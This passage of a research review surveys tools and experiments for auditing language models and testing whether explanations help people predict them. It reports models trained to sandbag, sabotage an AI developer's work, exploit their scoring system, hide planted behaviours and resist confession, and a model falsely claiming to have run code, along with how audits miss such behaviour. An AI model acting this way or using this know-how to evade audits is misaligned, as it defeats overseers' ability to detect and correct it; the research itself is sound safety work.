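Even with five features, Qwen got only about four more cases right in every hundred. Guo and colleagues conclude that it failed to extract information that was there, and suggest training users. They are probably right, but the comparison puts Qwen at a disadvantage. The ideal reasoner uses labelled cases to determine how often each feature appears with each network, whereas Qwen had only the feature's description. Qwen's instructions also asked whether the network was "toxic/harmful", and a rude comment in the input could lead it to answer yes for either network. Giving the auditor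 some practice cases with the answers would show how much of the gap comes from lacking information about which network each feature indicates.

The fourth and fifth features helped Qwen, although they gave an ideal reasoner almost no new information. Redundant evidence may help a reader who is unsure how to interpret any single label, so it is not necessarily best to end an explanation when further features add little information.

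### Newer tools

A tool can score poorly because of how it was built. *AuditBench* makes honesty steering look useless, but *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a rebuilt version found roughly 83% to 91% of behaviours in the document-trained models. The original version found 35% to 39%, and an investigator without steering found 42% to 44%. The rebuilt version uses different examples to identify the honesty direction and applies the steering differently. The published test covers only document-trained models, which are the easier half. This limit matters because one method in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, which compares a model with its earlier version, improves greatly on previous tools for document-trained models but stays near the baseline for transcript-trained ones.

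A more direct approach is to train the model to describe itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model, then trained one small add-on that makes each copy report its planted behaviour. With the add-on attached to the *AuditBench* models, which were not used to train it, the investigator found 59% of behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues put the next-best tool at 53%, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, which would reduce the lead to one percentage point.

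The add-on is better at identifying a model's habits than at finding their cause. On a model trained to exploit 52 supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, the add-on raised the number of resulting habits reported from 2 to 16, but it never revealed that the model was trying to get high scores.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success finding that cause, in a different model trained the same way. One part of their *natural language autoencoder* turns the model's internal activity at a point in the text into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. AI investigators with this tool identified the cause even without seeing any training data, and those with access to all the data also did better with it. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in either case. But when investigators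 could search only the part of the data that contained the incriminating documents, the search worked so well that the tool added nothing.

The result partly depends on which layer the tool reads. The researchers read the activity just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a relevant feature. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned some of the model's habits but never the scoring system. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The tool's descriptions also contain many false details, so the researchers look for themes that recur across neighbouring words.

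### Fine-tuning a few parameters

All these tools help an auditor work out what might be wrong. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test a suspicion the auditor already has. The auditor briefly trains the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, letting only a small fraction of the trainable parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should pick it up more easily than one that doesn't.

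Let $e_p$ be how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training a fraction $p$ of these parameters, and $e_1$ the same after training all of them. The measure is

$$R_p=\frac{e_p}{e_1}.$$

A value near 1 means a small change was enough to bring out the behaviour. If the fraction is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour and the difference between models disappears. Fractions from 3% to 25% were typically useful.

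Kane and colleagues first planted five behaviours that appeared only when the model's instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from clean ones. Training 5% of the parameters distinguished all five from their clean counterparts, without the auditor knowing what triggered the behaviour. The method also distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from their original version, using examples related but not identical to the planted behaviour. These seven were transcript-trained models with the tougher training against confession, and the other tools had failed on models of this kind. However, the researchers chose models that showed their behaviour clearly, and they knew which topic to test.

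Kane and colleagues also tested behaviours that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it never ran, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, $R_p$ was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two. This is encouraging, but ordinary safety training pushes against abuse and drug advice, so *any* model might learn false claims about code more easily. A comparison with a model that doesn't make such claims would settle whether this explains the result. Kane and colleagues did compare models for Gemma 3 27B's tendency to express distress, and Gemma needed fewer parameters than two others.

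The method can't help an auditor who has no suspicion to test, and it doesn't show when the behaviour occurs. Kane and colleagues have not measured its false-alarm or miss rates, or compared it with other tools in a realistic audit. It may be best suited to follow-up, testing guesses that an investigator has formed using the other tools.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Planting a behaviour in a model gives the test a known answer, but the planted behaviour may leave unusually clear traces. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small language models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Any remaining difference in how easily a tool found the habit should then come mostly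 from the training method.

Activation oracles led to the right habit 41% of the time on average across the directly trained models. The figure was 11% when the researchers worked the habit into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural habit might arise, and 16% when a clean model picked up the habit by learning from a directly trained model's ordinary answers. The ranking of training methods also changed between habits and between base models, so a tool's score on one kind of planted model is a poor guide to its score on another. The models had about a billion parameters and the habits had nothing to do with deception, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger systems.

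The introspection adapter shows a similar drop. For two *AuditBench* behaviours, Shenoy and colleagues found that the adapter reported the behaviour in 22% to 26% of answers when models acquired it after the adapter's training, and in 8% to 10% when models had it all along. A natural fault in a finished model is more like a behaviour the model had all along.

Some planted behaviours could be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that a model trained directly to underperform need not reason about doing so, whereas one that decided to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning. *AuditBench* models were also trained not to confess, and a model with an accidental fault would not have had that training. A tool's score on planted behaviours is therefore not necessarily an upper limit on how well it would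 find natural ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) finds that measures of a planted model's realism correlate with how easy it is to audit, but does not show that realism is the cause. As *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes, it remains unclear whether a tool's gains carry over to natural behaviours.

### Human investigators and audits before release

An AI investigator, unlike a person, can repeat an audit hundreds of times without remembering the answer. But how much explanations help it doesn't reliably show how much they would help a person if it ignores tools a person would use, or reads thousands of feature labels a person would skip.

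Games with human investigators have had mixed results. In an earlier game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found that a model was secretly exploiting flaws in its scoring system. The game by Taylor and colleagues included normal models. In that game, a team looking for deliberate underperformance classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five after it was allowed to retrain them. Both games had too few teams to show how much any one tool contributed.

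Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had a person and an AI agent audit models together. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless versions. The agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per audit run, with scores and summaries. A researcher who normally audits models before release then correctly identified all five models within two hours.

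The agent's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it combined thousands of notes. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations, and so closed another instance of the tool-to-agent gap. However, the game involved one skilled person judging five models that made no effort to hide. It also did not test any interpretability tool, so it doesn't show whether explanations of a model's internals would have helped.

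Anthropic has used such explanations in audits of models it was about to release. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their autoencoder to one such conversation, and the explanations repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the model switched to it, as if the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. They suspected faulty training data in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they later found such examples.

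In this case the explanation led the researchers to a specific cause that they could confirm without relying on the explanation. That is about the best evidence available when nobody planted the fault. But readers can't tell from a published success how many other leads failed, or how long the same team would have taken to find the data without the tool. An AI developer could measure both by recording every lead during an audit and giving the tool to a random subset of its auditors.

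## Testing whether explanations help people understand and predict a model

Understanding a model takes more than finding its faults, as an auditor does, because it also requires knowing what the model does when nothing is wrong. Researchers usually test this by asking people to predict the model's output. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, argue for this test with the example of a linear classifier, which people consider easy to understand because they can work out what it will do with any input. In an experiment described earlier, however, people barely beat guessing even when the text classifier they had to predict was linear, so this ability is worth testing rather than assuming.

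### How a prediction test works

In *forward simulation*, people predict the model's output on new inputs. In a learning phase before the test, they see inputs with the model's outputs, and some also see explanations. The test omits the explanations so that nobody can read the output from them.

In *counterfactual simulation*, people see an input, the model's output and perhaps an explanation of that output. They then predict what the model will do with an edited version of the input. The explanation can stay on the screen because it describes the original input. In both versions of the test, an explanation's utility is how much more accurately people predict with it than with the same inputs and outputs alone.

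A participant can do well on a poorly designed version of either test without knowing anything about the model. The glioma network grades 88% of scans correctly, so a surgeon who graded every tumour perfectly and ignored the network would predict 88% of its outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, prevent this by showing equal numbers of right and wrong outputs for each class, which would reduce the surgeon's score to 50%. In their counterfactual test, half of the edits change the output, so always answering "no change" also scores 50%. Researchers can also use a task in which participants have no idea what the true label is.

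A higher score on a balanced test doesn't guarantee a higher score in ordinary use. Suppose someone learns from an explanation to predict 80% of the network's right grades and 60% of its wrong ones. They would score 70% on the balanced test, well above the surgeon, but about 78% on ordinary scans, below the surgeon's 88%. Researchers should report accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong outputs, because a person who knows the subject needs an explanation mainly to predict the wrong ones.

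### User studies with classifiers

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One classifier labeled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples, predicted the classifier's outputs on new inputs, studied the same examples again with explanations, and predicted the outputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted outputs on edited inputs before and after seeing explanations for the original inputs.

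Besides LIME and Anchors, the students saw three kinds of explanation. One showed the most similar stored example (a *prototype*), another changed the input step by step until the output flipped, and the third combined these two with LIME and Anchors. The table shows the changes in accuracy in percentage points, with significant results in bold. The first two columns and the last two divide the same answers in different ways.

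| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Steps to a different output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The evidence for the two successes is weak. In 20 comparisons, an average of one would be significant by chance even if no explanation worked. Nobody repeated the test without explanations, so practice could account for part of any gain. The failures are also uncertain, because most margins of error were between 8 and 12 points.

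One of the edited reviews shows how an accurate explanation can be useless for prediction. The classifier labeled a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchors explained this with the word "bittersweet", meaning that reviews containing it nearly always get a positive output. The edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the output became negative. The rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it couldn't help students predict this change. After seeing explanations of various kinds, they got 7 of 13 predictions right.

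Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. The combined explanation got some of the highest ratings but did not significantly improve the accuracy of students' predictions. Hase and Bansal found no sign that students predicted better after seeing explanations they rated highly.

Colin and colleagues avoided the practice problem by giving each participant only one kind of explanation. They recruited 1,150 crowd workers, and their main analyses cover 723 who passed the screening, about 30 per condition. Each person went through three rounds. A round had five training images with the classifier's outputs, followed by seven new images without explanations. Participants could look back at the training images, so the test did not depend on memory.

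The researchers used three classifiers. One told wolves from huskies by the background, as in the study by Ribeiro and colleagues. Another sorted leaves into two plant families that lay people can't easily tell apart, and the last often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the animals, half of the outputs were wrong. A control group saw maps of eye-catching areas, computed without using the classifier. These are average accuracies over the three rounds, calculated from the published scores for each round:

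| Heatmap during training | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Eye-catching areas (control) | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| GradCAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Colin and colleagues measure utility as accuracy with explanations divided by accuracy without them. GradCAM scored 1.34 for wolves and huskies, the best result in the study, but 0.90 for foxes, where no method helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which part of an image the classifier uses but not what it responds to there. People can easily recognise snow behind a wolf once a heatmap highlights it, but they can't tell from a highlighted ear whether the classifier responds to its shape, size or colour.

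The result for leaves is harder to interpret because the researchers did not balance right and wrong outputs in that task. A heatmap that showed people where to look on a leaf could have taught them to tell the plants apart. They would then have predicted an accurate classifier's outputs without learning much about the classifier.

A common test of faithfulness deletes the pixels a heatmap highlights and records how far the classifier's score falls. The methods that did best on this test were not the most useful, and if anything, methods that scored higher were less useful. But the heatmaps also differed in how blurry, scattered and complicated they looked, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of faithfulness.

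Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, isolated the effect of correctness by controlling how accurate their heatmaps were. They showed 200 people curves that an "AI" sorted into two classes. Each curve contained an added peak (class A) or valley (class B) among random ones of similar size, and a heatmap marked its location. The researchers shifted the marked region so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the added feature, with about 50 people at each level. Each person had 20 training trials with feedback and 20 test trials without it. The heatmap stayed visible during the test, but its position was unrelated to the class, so it couldn't reveal the answer.

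| Share of the marked region that was correct | Average accuracy | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

So correctness matters when nothing else varies. The 69% average for perfect heatmaps combines one group who did very well with another who did no better than guessing. Less correct heatmaps mainly reduced the number who did well, and when heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. Even so, 37% of people at the lowest level of correctness agreed that they understood how the AI works, compared with 59% at the highest.

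The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Baer and colleagues found no meaningful drop from 70% to 55% and take this as a sign of a threshold. But people at the 70% level scored only about 4 points above the 50% expected from guessing, so the heatmaps had probably already stopped helping.

### Describing a model and predicting it

People can also describe a model correctly and still fail to predict what it will do. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, gave 43 people with machine learning experience two tasks involving classifiers that detect trains and buses. In one task, participants chose which of two classifiers was more likely to be right about an image. One of the classifiers had learned from mislabelled photographs and actually detected cars, vans and trucks. In the other task, participants predicted whether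 blurring part of an image would change a classifier's output.

Some participants saw heatmaps only in the 32 training examples, and others also saw them during the test. The researchers added an artificial "oracle" heatmap, drawn by simple rules so that its pattern indicated the right choice of classifier and gave strong hints about blurring.

| Heatmap | When shown | Choosing the better classifier | Predicting the effect of blurring |
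|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad | Training only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad | Training and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| GradCAM | Training only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| GradCAM | Training and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | Training only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle | Training and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

No heatmap made a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons, including the one designed to reveal the answer. With only about six people per group, the study could easily have missed a large benefit.

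Im and colleagues also asked participants to describe the classifiers. Of the 12 people who saw the oracle heatmap, 5 (41.7%) mentioned that one classifier mistook cars for trains or buses, compared with 1 of the 6 (16.7%) who saw no heatmap. The researchers conclude that explanations helped people describe the models, but chance could easily produce this difference in such small groups.

The blurring task gives stronger evidence, which suggests that the heatmaps hindered people. When the classifier had found no train or bus, blurring the image didn't change its answer. Five of the six people without heatmaps noticed this, compared with 3 of the 24 who saw SmoothGrad or GradCAM. A gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 500 experiments. People who studied each heatmap seem to have missed a pattern that was obvious from the outputs alone. One of them concluded instead that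 the classifier had trouble with vehicles seen at an angle.

### Testing language models' explanations of themselves

Researchers usually test explanations of language models by counterfactual simulation, because a question is easy to edit and a model can explain its own answer. Let $y$ be the model's answer to $x$, $e$ its explanation, and $y'$ its answer to an edited question $x'$. A predictor $P$, which can be a person or another model, guesses $y'$ with and without $e$. The *counterfactual simulatability* of the model given $e$ is how often the guess made with $e$ is right, and the utility of $e$ is the gain

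$$\Pr\bigl[P(x,y,e,x')=y'\bigr]-\Pr\bigl[P(x,y,x')=y'\bigr].$$

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this gain for 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions asked for a yes-or-no prediction about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease. For the edited question, the researchers used another real record that differed in at most two features, to avoid inventing medically implausible patients. Five language models, some of them among the 18, served as predictors.

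Explanations made predictions more accurate for every model, by 4 to 11 percentage points. The researchers divide the gain by the largest gain possible, so an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% scores about 33%. On this scale, the models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

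For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors got the edited question wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and said it was following a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Most failures were less troubling. In the income questions, explanations misled predictors more often when education or occupation changed, but not when sex or race did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly struggled to describe how they used the main features, not that they were hiding a social bias.

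Explanations helped both people and AI judges predict a model's answers to altered yes-or-no questions in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026). Accuracy rose by about 30 points for the weaker AI judge and about 15 for the stronger one. The gains also depended on how the researchers altered the questions, so a score from one set of edits may not hold for another. Some of the increase may have come from the judges guessing more often instead of declining to answer. Without explanations, the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time on one set of questions. This is below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that declining to answer counted as an error.

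Researchers can score an explanation by how well it helps someone predict a model's answers, so they can also train a model to give explanations that score higher. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added cues to questions, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". They rewarded reasoning traces that let another model predict what the answer would be without the cue. A model could still earn the reward while deferring to the professor, as long as its reasoning made this clear. Training raised the predictor's score by 35 points for cues of this kind, but by only 2 points for ordinary variations on a question. The gains also did not carry over to cues against an answer.

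### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

A planted cue is easy to explain because researchers know in advance what the cause might be. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use and worked out its causes by experiment. They ran a language model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collected 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged behaviour that seemed strange, then edited the prompt, collected 30 new responses and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

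In one case, the language model Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script with a function called randomNum, which takes a number called "max" and a number called "min". The function multiplies a random fraction $u$ by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, the result is

$$\lfloor 10u\rfloor+2,\qquad 0\le u<1.$$

The rounded part runs from 0 to 9, so the function returns 2 to 11. Gemma's output was 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

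That edit shows that the names matter, but not which name. Perhaps "max" alone misleads Gemma, or "min" alone, or the two together. Further edits separate these accounts:

| Version of the prompt | Responses with the error | Status of a claim that the edit matters |
|---|---|---|
| Original, "max" and "min" | 87% | |
| "a" and "b" | 3% | True |
| "a" and "min" | 17% | True |
| "max" and "offset" | 7% | True |
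| "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% | True |
| "range" and "offset" | 20% | True |
| "upper" and "lower" | 57% | Unclear |
| A request to find bugs in the function | 43% | Unclear |
| A comment explaining what the inputs do | 73% | False |
| The function without the rest of the script | 93% | False |

The error depends on a pair of names that suggest the two ends of a range, which is why "upper" and "lower" still produce it more than half the time. The name "max" alone doesn't cause it, since the error nearly vanished when "max" was paired with "offset". The same is true of "min".

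The last column follows the rule that Karvonen and colleagues used to turn their experiments into test questions. Each question is a claim that an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The rule leaves out edits with changes between 15 and 50 points because, with 30 responses per version, chance could decide whether the measured change was above or below 30 points. The false claims are plausible because the investigator had thought each edit worth trying.

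The researchers then tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity help an AI predictor judge these claims. The predictor saw the conversation and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also question an activation oracle, or read descriptions from a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. It could not change the prompt or the model's internal activity, since that would amount to running the experiment.

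The scores below are for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
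| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for another model under study, with more tool calls, and for the full set of claims before the researchers removed those with vague or tangled causes.

The predictors read the tools' output and changed their answers because of it, but the output rarely connected a cause with its effect. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but connected them as cause and effect for only 3 of 479 true claims. Without such a link, Opus became more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

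Sometimes the descriptions misled the predictor. In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to examples of famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that the default didn't matter, though it had leaned towards the right answer when given only the conversation.

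The same kinds of tools have helped investigators find some planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour shows up as something out of place in the model's activity, such as a topic that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural mistake is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, so nothing looks out of place. They tested AI predictors rather than people, and a predictor that could infer less from the conversation alone might have gained more from the tools. It is also unclear whether the missing connection is absent from the model's activity or just hard to extract from it.

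### Training models to predict themselves

Claims with known answers can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model one of its own conversations alongside a claim about an edit, and trained it to answer yes or no. They did this with a small model, Qwen3-8B, and a much larger one, Qwen3.5-397B. Both improved substantially on behaviours they had not seen in training, and did about as well as Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations.

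The ability carried over to planted cues, which were absent from the training data. Before training, Qwen3-8B always reported that the user's stated opinion had influenced it, whether or not it had. After training, it reported this influence in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model became better at ranking cases but still hardly ever reported an influence, identifying only 11% of the cases in which the user's opinion had influenced it.

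Training models to explain themselves in their own words worked less well. Before training, their explanations did not help other models judge the claims. After training, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the explanations confidently named specific causes and were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues got positive results, but on a very different task. A model that classifies patients can list the features it weighs, and a predictor can apply that list to the next patient. Asking Gemma why it got the range wrong requires it to explain a mistake it has not detected.

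A model might predict itself well because it has *privileged access*, information about its own workings that an outside observer lacks. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen, and did the same with claims about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it.

By contrast, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain their own internal processes did so better than other models trained to explain them, including more capable ones. Its questions were narrower, however, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model may need far more data before it shows any advantage on broad ones. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reports that models sometimes detect when researchers inject a concept into their internal activity. It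 also cites an experiment in which models were no better at estimating their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their answers are, than at estimating other models'.

A model can report accurately on itself without observing its own processing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment that gave models random preferences, such as how much weight to put on each feature of a product. The weights the models reported correlated at about 0.5 with the weights that drove their choices, and further training raised the correlation to about 0.75. But the training could have taught the models facts about their preferences, which they then recalled without observing how they made their choices.

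Someone who wants to predict a model cares less about the source of an explanation's accuracy than about how often the explanation is right. The source matters more to an auditor who suspects the model of deception. If an outside model can learn from the same experiments to predict the suspected model equally well, the auditor doesn't need to rely on that model's own account.

### Whether prediction amounts to understanding

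The curve experiment by Baer and colleagues gives the clearest reason to doubt that people who can predict a model's outputs understand the rule it uses. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 people correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 test outputs. Someone guessing would do that well about once in 170 attempts, so luck can't explain the result. But only 12 of the 23 named the right rule. Nine named a wrong one, such as the overall trend of the curve, and two reported no pattern.

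Some of these participants may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words, which is hard with abstract curves. Others may have learned how to use the heatmap without forming a correct idea of the AI. Because the heatmap was still on the screen during the test, we can't tell these possibilities apart. Removing it would have made the curves almost impossible to classify, but researchers could have asked what the AI would do if someone flattened the peak or tilted the whole curve. People who thought the AI used the trend would have answered differently from people who had found the rule.

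Prediction is therefore a better test of understanding when rival accounts of the model imply different answers to the questions. Someone who has only memorised that renaming the inputs fixes Gemma's error will predict the result for "a" and "b" but will have no basis for predicting what happens with "max" and "offset". Asking people to also describe the model helps researchers find out which rival accounts to test.

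Someone who predicts a model's behavior perfectly may still not know enough to change it. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains models to behave consistently with their explanations, gives the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". This is a poor policy, but anyone who knows it can predict every refusal and spot the harmful requests that will get through. They still don't know what happens inside the network or which training data produced the policy, and a developer may need to know both to change it.

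A person can also understand a model's behaviour and still fail to predict it, because some behaviour is unpredictable. Karvonen and colleagues excluded cases such as a story whose heroine changes from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit. Someone who knows that the choice of name is close to random understands it about as well as anyone can, but will often predict the wrong name. Asking people for probabilities and grading them with a proper scoring rule gives such a person credit for what they know.

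Nor does the ability to predict a model guarantee better decisions with it, as the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues showed.

### Why not just run the model

Karvonen and colleagues concede that doing well on their test is not useful in itself, because anyone who can use a model can make an edit and see what happens. They defend the test as a stand-in for questions that nobody can settle by experiment. For example, a developer may want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested, though it never said so.

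Running the model also shows only how it behaves in the cases that someone thinks to try. Most programmers who saw Gemma's mistake would not think of renaming the inputs. An explanation could spare them a long search by suggesting that edit, but the claims test can't measure this benefit because it supplies the edit.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that current tools are needed for such suggestions either. They took four published cases in which the natural language autoencoder had led researchers to a cause, including the Claude model that answered English questions in Russian. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause, and asked for five guesses. In every case, both models' first three guesses included the published cause at least 60% of the time. The test covered only four cases, and the researchers already knew that each behaviour had an identifiable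 cause. Still, the result means that a tool's suggestions need to be compared with a baseline, such as guesses from a language model given only a description of the behaviour.

A fair test of this use would give investigators a strange behaviour and full access to the model, then compare how many experiments they need to find the cause with and without the explanation. The investigations behind the claims used roughly 10 to 15 edits each, with 30 responses per edit, and cost about $2 in fees for the investigating model. To be worth reading, an explanation would have to make such investigations noticeably shorter or cheaper.

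The case for explanations is strongest where experiments are impossible or misleading. For example, rewriting a prompt so that it looks less like a test also changes its content, so a change in behaviour might have nothing to do with the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Three tools failed on questions with checkable answers. They might still work here, but developers have little reason to trust a tool's account of a hidden motive until the same tool can identify causes they can check.
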